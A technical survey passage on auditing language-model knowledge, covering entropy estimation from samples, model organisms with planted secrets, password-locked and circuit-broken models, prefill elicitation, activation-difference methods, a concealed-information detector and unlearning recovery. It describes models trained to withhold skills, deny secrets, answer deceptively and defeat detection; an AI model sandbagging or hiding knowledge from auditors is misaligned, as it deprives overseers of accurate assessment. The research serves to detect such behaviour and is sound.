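McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a correction from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. It starts with the number of answers that appeared exactly once, $f_1$. Many one-off answers suggest that more are still missing. The Good–Turing formula estimates how much of the total probability the observed answers cover:

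$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose ten replies contain one answer five times, a second answer twice, and three others once each. Then $\hat C$ is 0.7, so answers that haven't appeared hold about 30% of the probability. The Chao–Shen estimate uses this figure to correct the entropy:

$$\hat H=-\sum_a\frac{\hat C\hat p_a\log_2(\hat C\hat p_a)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_a)^n}$$

It scales every frequency down by the coverage, then gives extra weight to answers that could easily have been missed. In the example, it raises the entropy estimate from 1.96 bits to 2.61.

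If all ten replies are different, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula fails. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with a second estimate based on how similar the replies are in meaning. They tested the result on five open-weight models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using ten samples per question, and compared it with an estimate from 100 samples and the models' own probabilities. On a set of biomedical questions, the correction reduced the mean squared error by more than half, from between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model, to between 0.69 and 0.83.

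When all ten replies agree, the estimated entropy is zero and no correction helps, even though other answers could have up to 26% of the probability under the exact version of the zero-success bound.

### How well samples replace logprobs

In some tasks, rough estimates are good enough. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box LLMs through Self-Queries*, tried to predict whether a model's answer was right by asking about 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They recorded the probability of "yes" for each question and trained a simple classifier on these numbers. Where an API hides the probabilities, the auditor can ask each follow-up question $s$ times and use the share of yeses. If the classifier learns from $m$ labelled examples, its error shrinks at the rate

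$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{\sqrt m}{s}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary error from having limited examples. The second comes from sampling, and it grows with $m$ unless the auditor also takes more samples. For both terms to shrink at the same rate, $s$ has to grow in proportion to $m$.

The loss from sampling was smaller in practice. With GPT-3.5 on two sets of questions, replacing probabilities with samples lowered the AUC by less than two points. But Sam and colleagues simulated these samples from the logprobs OpenAI returned, so their test doesn't cover changes in the model or differences between servers. The classifier also combines dozens of noisy numbers, which an auditor asking about a single fact can't do. Unrelated sentences sometimes worked better than the follow-up questions, so good predictions don't show that the model can report on its own knowledge.

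Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, used both logprobs and repeated sampling in one experiment. They gave models examples of a rule that matched each number from 0 to 15 with another, then asked for the next match. Some rules swapped numbers in pairs, so if 3 led to 9, then 9 led to 3. The researchers could calculate the ideal probabilities exactly, and they compared the entropy of these with that of the models' answers. For OpenAI's models, they used the top five logprobs and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other numbers. For Claude and Gemini, they took 20 samples per question.

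Average entropy errors ranged from 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.07 bits for GPT-4o-mini. The 95% margins were ±0.08 bits with logprobs and ±0.15 bits with samples. The margin with samples may be wider partly because Claude was tested on only half as many sequences as the other models.

The margins also leave out the entropy shortfall, because Dalal and colleagues calculated them by resampling the sequences, and every sequence has the same problem. If a model spread its probability evenly over all 16 numbers, 20 samples would give an average estimate of 3.4 bits instead of 4. That shortfall is four times the stated margin and slightly larger than Claude's measured error. It would be smaller if the model favoured a few numbers. Dalal and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise rankings.

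### Adding up hidden reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, repeated sampling can estimate an answer's overall probability, summed over every run of reasoning that might lead to it. A logprob can't give this total, because nobody can list all the runs. Each complete reply draws one run at random, so the share of replies that say Canberra is an unbiased estimate of that answer's overall probability, even if the auditor can't see the reasoning.

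An auditor who also receives logprobs can average them over $n$ runs:

$$\hat P(a\mid q)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(a\mid q,r_i)$$

Averaging token probabilities across samples is more precise than counting answers only if the model is still undecided when it starts to write the answer. Otherwise the average is almost the same as the count. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when comparing token probabilities with the models' stated confidence. Once a model had named an answer in its reasoning, the probability of the final token was no longer a fair measure of its uncertainty.

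*Self-consistency* is a common method that takes the most frequent answer over many runs. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it relies on wrong reasoning leading to scattered answers while right reasoning converges. More runs don't help if the model usually converges on the wrong answer. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates the two sources of error. For a correct answer with probability $p$, the expected squared error is

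$$\underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{too few samples}}+\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{the model itself}}$$

If 40% of runs reach Canberra and the rest reach Sydney, going from ten runs to a hundred reduces the first term from 0.024 to 0.0024 but leaves the second at 0.36. The extra runs only make Sydney more likely to win the vote.

The probability of an answer can also change when a model reasons first. In the number puzzles, GPT-4o's most likely next token was right 21.4% of the time. When Dalal and colleagues told it to think step by step, its written answers were right only 9.0% of the time, barely above the 6.25% expected from guessing. However, they used a single prompt, and GPT-4o is an old model without special training in reasoning. Reasoning improved Qwen3-0.6B's answers to logic problems. An auditor should therefore report whether a test estimated the probability of an answer with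 or without reasoning.

### Forced choice, stated confidence and top-k lists

Forced choice reduces the number of samples needed because it leaves only a few possible answers. For example, an auditor could use it to estimate the margins behind Qwen3-0.6B's identical YES answers. A margin of 3.6 gives NO a probability of 2.7%, and a margin of 2.1 gives it 10.9%. If the model could write only YES or NO, a hundred samples of each at a temperature of 1 would usually be enough to tell these margins apart. Telling a margin of 2.9 from one of 2.8 would take roughly 15,000 samples of each.

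Asking a model to choose between given answers shows only which of them it is more likely to pick. If choosing simply rescaled the original probabilities, two answers with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01% would become 91% and 9%. The model would then pick the first answer 91% of the time, though it gives that answer only about once in 1,000 samples when no options are offered.

A single forced answer also doesn't show when the model found two answers almost equally likely. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 96,800 journal articles from one to four stars. They compared the ratings with the average official scores of the university departments that had submitted the articles. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, gave a closer match than using the model's single answer.

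**Stated confidence** is the percentage a model gives when asked for one. Thelwall and Yang also asked for the percentage chance of each rating, which worked much worse. The most common reply was 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four, but more than 90% of the model's actual ratings for the articles that received this reply were three stars. The token probabilities closely matched the ratings the model gave when asked again.

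A token probability is the chance that the model will write a particular token, which can be far from the chance that the resulting answer is true. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to roll a six-sided die ten times, in separate requests, and it answered 4 every time. The token had an average probability of 96%, or 92% when the prompt said that the die was fair. It does not follow that GPT-4.1 would estimate the chance of rolling a 4 at above 90%.

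When Michael and colleagues asked 11 models how likely their answers were to be correct, the estimates averaged 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. Whether the estimates were too high or too low depended on the difficulty of the task. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death. They put the chance of being within one year at 34.2%, when it was actually 9.6%, and the chance of being within 20 years at 80.5%, when it was actually 92.0%. Estimates from the five reasoning models matched the true chances much more closely than those from the other models, with an average correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48. All 11 models are now at least a generation old, so current ones may do better.

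The models also tended to round. Ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models in 61.1%. The smallest multiple above zero is 5%, or 4.3 bits of surprisal, so rounded percentages can't distinguish a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

**Top-k lists** limit how probable the tokens they leave out can be. If the last token in a list of 20 has a probability of 0.2%, any missing token has a surprisal of at least 9 bits. This bound is slightly tighter than the one from 1,000 failed samples, and it takes one request. As with failed samples, the true surprisal could be much higher.

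Researchers treat the missing 3% in different ways. Toney-Wails and Wails put missing probability into one extra "other" token, which makes the entropy slightly too low. Dalal and colleagues spread it evenly over the remaining tokens, which gives the highest possible entropy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 3% would add 0.15 bits by the first method and 0.65 by the second, so an auditor can report the two results as lower and upper limits. Thelwall and Yang gave missing ratings a probability of zero, which is harmless for an average score but would wrongly suggest that the model could never give those ratings.

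Longer answers cause a further problem, because each list covers one token and follows only the reply that the model generated. If "Port" appears as an alternative first token with a probability of 30%, it could begin Port Moresby, Port Louis or Port Vila. To find out, the auditor has to prefill "Port" and read the next list, or keep sampling until a reply starts with "Port".

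## Fine-tuning experiments with planted knowledge

Someone who asks a closed model the same question a thousand times and never gets the fact they want can't tell whether the model lacks it. To measure how often open-ended probing misses something, an experimenter has to know beforehand what the model knows, and nobody has a complete list for a model trained on much of the web. Researchers therefore train a fact, a secret or a skill into an open-weight model and test whether auditors who haven't been told about it can find it.

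The training examples contain or imply the planted knowledge, and researchers often add examples in which the model refuses to reveal it. They then check that the model has learned the knowledge, usually with a task that is easy only for a model that has it. Auditors with different levels of access then search for the knowledge, and the researchers score what they find. A method that finds 13 of 33 planted secrets has missed 61% of them. The auditors are usually language models, which are cheap to run and can repeat the same search many times, though researchers have also used professional teams. The trained models are known as model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

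Some model organisms make unfair tests. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that if a model reveals its planted knowledge after a few prompts, an auditor's success mainly shows that the model was weak at hiding it. *AuditBench* (2026) makes the same criticism of models that readily reveal theirs. If the training has damaged the knowledge itself, an auditor's failure is also uninformative. Finke and colleagues call the two requirements robustness and retention. They check retention by looking for the answer in the model's hidden reasoning when its reply leaves the answer out. This check can miss knowledge that the model has but doesn't write in its reasoning.

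### Skills locked behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies models that perform a task well if the prompt contains a certain password and badly if it doesn't. The researchers know the password, so they can measure a model's full skill and then see how much of it an auditor can bring out without the password. According to Finke and colleagues, both prompting and further training easily bring out the hidden skill.

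*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), added a more stubborn version. It used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's activations when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both versions. On a programming task, only further training worked on the circuit-broken model. An outsider who can't train a closed model would therefore have missed that skill. (Training can also teach a model something new, so researchers have tried to measure in bits how much information it supplies.)

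### Secrets that a model uses but won't state

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted facts that a model acts on but denies knowing. They used three settings:

| Setting | Open model | Trained behaviour | Source of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | Gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never writes it | Hints in the training conversations, which never contain the word |
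| Secret side constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | Follows an encoded instruction but won't decode it for the user | The prompt |
| User gender | Gemma 2 9B | Gives advice that suits a woman (or a man) but denies knowing the user's gender | Advice in the training conversations, which never state the gender |

The encoded instructions used Base64, a standard way of writing text as letters and digits that people can't read at sight. The researchers also checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked the Taboo model to pick any word and give a hint about it, and it hinted at its secret word. In all three settings, the trained models did about as well on such checks as the original models did with the secret in the prompt.

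A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus whatever a given method had added, and then guessed the secret. It was told in advance what kind of secret to look for. In the gender setting it had to choose between male and female, so random guessing would be right half the time.

Direct questions mostly produced refusals, which contain no clues. Filling the prompt with conversations in which an assistant gives away other people's secrets also failed, perhaps because the method tends to need many examples and Gemma 2 accepts only about 8,000 tokens. Raising the temperature helped only slightly.

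Prefilling the model's reply with an opening such as "My secret is:" worked much better. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that its training in secrecy applies mainly to the assistant's side of the conversation. These two methods did best in all three settings, and the auditor's success rate passed 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. (For the encoded instruction, this is a score for how close the best of five guesses came in meaning, and not a share of exact matches.)

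Neither method worked well on Taboo. In a preliminary test of ten openings, nine never produced the secret word and the tenth produced it 5% of the time. The model seldom refused, but it often wrote another word, such as "secret". When Cywiński and colleagues combined the prefill with a request for the word in another language, the success rate rose sharply. They suspect that the training had suppressed the English word "gold" but not its translations.

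The gender results depended heavily on the wording of the prefill. Across ten similar prefills, the preliminary success rate ranged from 44.6%, slightly worse than guessing, to 88.0%. The researchers could pick the best one because they knew the right answers. Picking one at random would have given an average success rate of 59%. Without an answer key, an auditor would have to try many prefills and look for agreement among the replies. On closed models that reject prefills, users can only ask the kinds of questions that did badly here.

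Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor information from inside the model. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to the activations from a middle layer, which gives a list of the tokens the model seems to favour at that point. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into features that people can often interpret. When the Taboo model described a metal that resists rust, the logit lens listed "gold" in several languages.

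On ordinary questions, both methods generally helped the auditor guess the secret more often than it could from the text alone. The same information from the original models, before fine-tuning, didn't help, apart from a slight benefit in the encoded setting, where the original Llama could already read some Base64. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of features.

On direct questions about the secret, the internal methods still helped with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though less than prefilling did. They hardly helped with Taboo. A model can refuse to name its word without using the word in its calculations, and its activations may then contain no trace of it. Even an auditor who has the weights does better to ask a question that makes the model use what it knows. In the gender setting, the auditor could ask a health question whose answer differs between men and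 women.

### Comparing a model before and after training

The auditor in those tests knew what kind of secret to look for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) didn't tell their auditor, GPT-5, what kind of secret to expect. It had to work out what the fine-tuning had been about for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, for instance that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Others had been trained on bad medical or financial advice, six had been trained to play Taboo, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

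One version of the auditor could only send prompts, up to 50, to both the fine-tuned model and the original. It identified the broad objective for 39% of the models and specific details for 1%. Another version could send only five prompts but also saw a comparison of the two models' activations. It identified the broad objective for 91% and specific details for 30%.

To make the comparison, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and took the average:

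$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $N$ is the number of texts. Although the texts had nothing to do with the planted facts, when the researchers converted the average into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. They also added a magnified version of $\bar\delta_j$ to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model began to write about cat coffee.

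The informed auditor therefore started with a strong clue to the subject, while the other had to find it among everything a person might ask about. With no prompts, the informed auditor still identified the broad objective for 82% of the models and specific details for 24%, so most of its advantage must have come from the comparison rather than from better questions. The steered text also resembled the training documents, which explains how the auditor could find details. A few questions on the right subject probably also reveal more than fifty scattered ones.

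The 30-to-1 ratio for details is much less certain than the ratio for broad objectives. The 1% is presumably a percentage of auditor runs, since 1% of 33 models is less than one model. Each configuration had five runs per model, or 165 total, so 1% would be one or two successes.

### Recovering planted facts from logits

Comparing activations requires the weights of both models. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered more detail from logits alone. In their method, the model continues plain text without conversation formatting, because a model in its assistant role tends to stay on the user's subject. The prompt is empty or a single word such as "The" or "In". Almost anything could follow, so the original model doesn't strongly favor any continuation, and whatever the fine-tuning made more likely has the best chance of appearing in the output.

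For every possible next token $x$, the method then combines the two models' probabilities:

$$s(x)=(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\beta\log p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

The software converts these scores back into probabilities and draws the next token. At $\beta=0$ this is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. A larger $\beta$ favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. At $\beta=1$, the setting used in the main tests, a token's weight is its fine-tuned probability squared, divided by its original probability.

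Suppose, using invented numbers, that the text so far is "Bake the cake at". The fine-tuned model gives "350" a probability of 0.5 and "450" a probability of 0.2, while the original gives them 0.5 and 0.02. The weight of "350" is $0.5^2/0.5$, or 0.5, and the weight of "450" is $0.2^2/0.02$, or 2. If these are the only two candidates, the method produces "450", the planted temperature, 80% of the time. To avoid nonsense, it ignores any token whose fine-tuned probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.

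Brzozowski and colleagues tested five sets of planted facts in four models, using the same false-fact models as Minder and colleagues. They generated 50 pieces of text from each, had a language model summarise them, and graded the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or procedures. The average grade was 4 or higher in 16 of the 20 cases. Comparing activations averaged 2.42 under the same grading, a score that usually means the method identified the subject and little else.

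The original model seemed to matter more for the larger of the two models. Without it ($\beta=0$), the text from a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters still scored 3.71, so the vague openings and plain text accounted for most of the method's success. The text from Qwen3-32B scored only 1.82. Two models can't establish a trend, but the result suggests that sampling alone may find less in larger models. An outsider can't run the full method on GPT-6 Astra because it returns no logprobs, and the method also requires access to the model from before the fine-tuning.

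The method also recovered a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to plant. The model that wrote the false documents had repeatedly invented her, and she appeared in the recovered text as a cake researcher, a drug regulator and a specialist in Roman concrete. An auditor with a list of questions would be unlikely to ask about her. But how often she appeared in the recovered text was a poor guide to how often she appeared in the training data, since 49% of the recovered cake texts mentioned her, compared with only 0.5% of the cake documents.

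### Telling a withheld answer from a missing one

A model that hides an answer can give the same wrong reply as a model that never knew it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to distinguish the two by adapting the concealed information test from police work. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several plausible decoys and looks for a stronger physical reaction to the true one. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and compares its activations at the end of each option.

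The method first needs a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, it takes the activations for the right option, $x_{q,\text{right}}$, and subtracts the average for the wrong ones. The mean of these differences is a direction, $w$, and every option $j$ in a new question gets a score $r_j$ for how far its activations point that way:

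$$w=\frac1{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\left(x_{q,\text{right}}-\bar x_{q,\text{wrong}}\right)\qquad\qquad r_j=x_j\cdot w$$

The method treats the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises. Ten known questions were enough to find a useful direction.

Dingeto told eight open-weight models to contradict what they knew. The method still picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. It also scored 93% on a password-locked Gemma model from *The Elicitation Game* and 90% on a circuit-broken one, both trained to answer wrongly.

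### Controls against false positives

Such a method could find the right answer from clues in the questions rather than from what the model knows, so Dingeto checked for this in several ways. If the method had relied on such clues, it should also have done well on questions that the eight models couldn't answer even when they tried, but it was right only 28% to 40% of the time on these. In a separate test with a model trained to answer wrongly, the method found 82% of the hidden answers, while a classifier that saw only the wording of the options found 30%.

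If a model always gives the wrong answer to two-option questions, a classifier can find the right one by picking the opposite. One linear probe reached 98.5% this way. Dingeto also checked for this problem by training the probe on honest answers and testing it on deceptive ones. The probe fell to chance, but the recognition method still worked.

The method also picks the best of many layers, so its score is partly due to luck. To see how high a score could arise by luck alone, Dingeto shuffled the labels and again took the best layer each time. The scores on hidden answers were clearly higher than those from shuffled labels.

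A further comparison used unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. After one method, recognition in Gemma fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. A second method, used on another model, lowered recognition only from 91% to 51%. A low score can't show whether knowledge was removed or was never there, and it doesn't rule out that further training would restore the knowledge.

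In practice, an auditor doesn't know the right answer and has to decide which wrong replies to treat as suspicious. Dingeto's detector looks for questions where the model recognises one option strongly but chooses another. It needs an earlier version of the model from before it learned to conceal. The AUC here is the chance that a concealed answer gets a higher score than an unknown one:

| Model | Wording of the options | Model's outputs | Activations | Outputs and activations |
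|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.718 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.899 |

For the first model, the detector ranks more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order, so an auditor who relied on it for single questions would make many false accusations. The outputs worked well for the other two models because those models spread probability more evenly over the options when their answers were wrong. An auditor without logprobs might be able to estimate that spread by repeated sampling.

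In another test, Dingeto compared a model's deceptive answers with its honest ones on the same questions. As the model became more confident in its wrong answers, the AUC for detecting deception from its outputs fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the AUC for detecting it from its activations stayed near 0.95.

### Withheld answers to open questions

Open-ended questions have no list of options, so Dingeto built one from the model's own samples. On general-knowledge questions where an honest Gemma model had produced both right and wrong answers, the method picked a right one 71% of the time, compared with 42% for picking at random and 56% for picking the most frequent answer. When the model had been trained to withhold answers, the method was right 74% of the time, but a classifier given only the wording of the candidates reached 68%. Dingeto concedes that this margin is small, because the right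 answer is often the one that best fits the question.

Dingeto therefore relies more on a second measure, the highest recognition score among the candidates. It separated withheld answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.776, which is 0.123 higher than with the model's behaviour alone. The result comes from one model and one kind of question. The free-form test also lacked the main control from the multiple-choice version, a clean set of unknown questions to serve as a baseline.

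The larger difficulty is obtaining the candidates. Dingeto collected some from the model in its normal state and others under conditions designed to bring out its real answers, such as the trigger it was trained on. An auditor who already has the trigger can read the real answers directly. The method can only rank the candidates it is given, and without the trigger, the right answer might never be among them.

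A developer could also train a model to defeat the test. Dingeto did this with a Gemma model, which still answered 71% of the questions correctly when given its trigger. Without the trigger, recognition fell to 34%, compared with 31% for unknown questions. Dingeto has withdrawn an earlier report that a fixed direction could detect knowledge despite this kind of training, because the result was an error.

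### Why planted knowledge may be unrepresentative

Researchers can use these experiments to measure the share of planted secrets that a method recovers, rank methods on the same models, and quantify how much questioning misses. In the study by Minder and colleagues, questioning with 50 prompts failed to reveal the broad objective for 61% of the models and specific details for 99%. This is good evidence that a capable auditor can question a model at length and fail to notice something it has learned. There are several reasons not to apply the same percentages to what a closed model learned in ordinary training.

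Narrow fine-tuning is much easier to detect than most training. When every document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by favouring baking regardless of the input. Minder and colleagues tested whether this explained the readable traces by replacing the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's version. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they examined, while predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them. The models had overfitted by learning a constant bias towards the fine-tuning material.

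Mixing ordinary text into the training reduced the habit. With equal amounts of planted and ordinary text, the auditors' average grades no longer reached the level for finding the broad objective, even when they saw the activation comparison. Yet two of the three models still held the planted beliefs nearly as firmly as before, though the beliefs weakened in the third, a Llama model. Training can therefore teach a model a fact without leaving the trace that made the informed auditor so successful. Facts from pre-training are unlikely to leave that trace, because they are mixed with an enormous variety of other text.

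The same problem can affect how methods rank. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues found internal methods very effective on Taboo. They had trained the Taboo model almost entirely on Taboo conversations, and they later decided that this had made its activations unrealistically easy to read. In the revised version, ordinary chat outnumbers the conversations that introduce the secret by ten to one, and the internal methods hardly help when the auditor asks for the word directly. The same objection may apply to Brzozowski and colleagues' verbatim recovery, because their main tests used models trained on planted documents without such a mixture.

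Trained secrecy also differs from a failure to recall. The Taboo model uses its word whenever it gives a hint, and has learned only not to write it. Prefilling a reply can get around that kind of refusal, but is much less likely to help a model that can't recall the bassist of Love and Money. Providing the surrounding article or time to reason helped with such facts, and neither method is aimed at secrecy. Dingeto's study doesn't cover failures to recall either, because it counts a question as known only if the model answers correctly in every ordering of the options, which excludes facts that a model recalls only on some attempts.

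The amount of training is also unusual. In the mixing experiments, Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each set of false facts, which contained only 5 to 15 key facts. An obscure fact on the web may appear on a handful of pages. Repeating planted facts so often probably makes them easier to elicit with questions than natural ones.

Other features of the experiments have the opposite effect. Cywiński and colleagues trained their models specifically to resist direct questions, which makes questioning look less effective than it would be against ordinary forgetting. The auditors who missed 61% of the objectives also did not know what subject to ask about, whereas an auditor checking whether a model can name a particular person does. The opposing effects partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much, so the true miss rate for natural knowledge could be higher or lower than 61%.

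To settle this, researchers would need a large sample of natural facts that a model certainly holds, including facts it rarely recalls. Planting more secrets in the same way would not be enough. WikiProfile comes closest, but it covers only Wikipedia, and some of its passages may reveal the answer. The miss rate remains unknown for the private records and technical details that an auditor is more likely to worry about.

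## How much knowledge fine-tuning reveals and how much it adds

If an auditor trains a model on a thousand chemistry questions and its score on a chemistry test rises from 30% to 70%, the model may have already known the extra answers and only learned to give them, or it may have learned them from the training. Researchers call the first case elicitation and the second teaching. An auditor who mistakes teaching for elicitation will overstate what the model knew before training, but treating every gain as teaching would miss knowledge that anyone with the same thousand questions could bring out.

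### Testing on facts the training can't teach

One solution is to test the model only on facts that the training examples neither contain nor imply. Training a model on the birth years of 600 people gives it no information about when an unrelated person was born. If the model can give that person's birth year only after this training, it must have stored the year beforehand.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this design to find out whether unlearning deletes facts from the weights or only stops the model from stating them. The World Health Organization, for instance, dates from 1948. If an unlearning method $U$ really deletes that date, it should leave the same weights, apart from random variation, as it would if the true date were 1949. With $Y$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning, the condition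 is

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger test it with an attack. They randomly split the facts into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$, and apply the unlearning to both. Then they retrain the model on $T$ and ask it about the facts in $V$. If the unlearning only taught the model to suppress such facts in general, retraining on $T$ should undo the suppression and also bring back the facts in $V$.

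Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. Three of the four datasets covered things the model had learned in pre-training: the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about biological and computer security. The fourth gave birth years for invented people, which Deeb and Roger first trained into the model. They used plain sentences to make the model unlearn the facts but four-option questions to retrain and test it, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

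They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the target facts badly while it stays good at other text. RMU disturbs the model's activations on the target subjects. The last method trains the model on wrong answers. In the main results, unlearning cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other questions. Deeb and Roger then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

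For the facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. Even when RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce the model's accuracy on other questions to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the event dates.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovers, because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 53%, which is still most of the way (79%) from guessing to the original score.

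The invented birthdays gave a different result. Retraining recovered most of them after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, planted facts may be easier to erase than facts learned in pre-training, and testing only on planted facts would make an unlearning method look better than it is.

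The design works only if $T$ contains no information about $V$. Deeb and Roger tested this by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on $V$ was 31.2%. That is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is the highest score from many training runs, and each score has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. The design can easily go wrong. In an earlier version of the birthday data, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining with those data did recover the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared.

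They also built a model in which the facts were certainly present. They trained the birthdays into the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. The model also had to keep answering questions about other invented people, so it couldn't just refuse to discuss birthdays. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the target birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining on $T$ raised it to 83% on the target birthdays left out of $T$.

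A high score on $V$ is therefore strong evidence that the model had stored the facts. A low score is weaker evidence that it hadn't, because if the facts were hidden in different parts of the network, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. The design also suits facts better than skills. Deeb and Roger point out that it would be hard to divide programming into two halves so that practising one doesn't help with the other. For skills, researchers have instead tried to measure how much information the training supplied.

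### Adding up surprisal as a model learns

If a model improves greatly after training that contained very little information, it must have had most of the skill already. To apply this argument, researchers measure how much information a set of training examples gave a particular model. They use prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding, a method from the 1980s.

The model sees the first question and gives a probability to every possible answer. The researcher records the surprisal of the right answer, trains the model on it, and moves on to the next question. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, write the total for $n$ examples as

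$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its right answer, and $\theta_{i-1}$ is the set of model weights after training on the earlier examples. MDL stands for minimum description length.

The total is also the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time in a code based on the model's probabilities, which uses fewer bits for answers the model considers more likely. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. By the end, Bob has a copy of the trained model without Alice sending any weights, and the coded answers she sent add up to the number of bits in the formula.

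The calculation needs token probabilities, because the same right answer adds 0.97 bits to the total at a probability of 51% and 0.01 bits at 99%. An auditor with text-only access could estimate each probability by repeated sampling, but would have to do it again before every update. With 1,000 examples and 100 samples for each, the auditor would send 100,000 requests to a model that changes 1,000 times. A provider could calculate the total much more easily, because the training loss that its software already records is an average surprisal.

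### Excess description length

The total surprisal includes noise that no model could learn to predict. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the number of bits the finished model would need for the same number of new questions:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\mathrm{MDL}-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

$L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average surprisal of the right answer on test questions after training. The difference, called the excess description length (EDL), measures how much the model learned from the training examples that also helps it with new ones.

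If the right answers are chosen by coin flip, the model's loss is about one bit per answer during training and still one bit per answer on new questions afterwards, so the EDL is about zero. Even if the model has memorised every training answer, that doesn't help it with new questions. The EDL can be negative if training goes on so long that the model gets worse at new questions.

Imagine two models that start by giving the right answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 50% and end by giving it 95%. The quick model gets there after one example, and the slow model improves all at once after 200. Each example before the improvement costs 1 bit, each later one costs 0.074, and the EDL depends on how many examples the training set contains:

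| Training examples | Quick model, EDL | Quick model, EDL per example | Slow model, EDL | Slow model, EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 bits | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.93 bits | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.93 bits | 0.005 | 185 bits | 0.93 |
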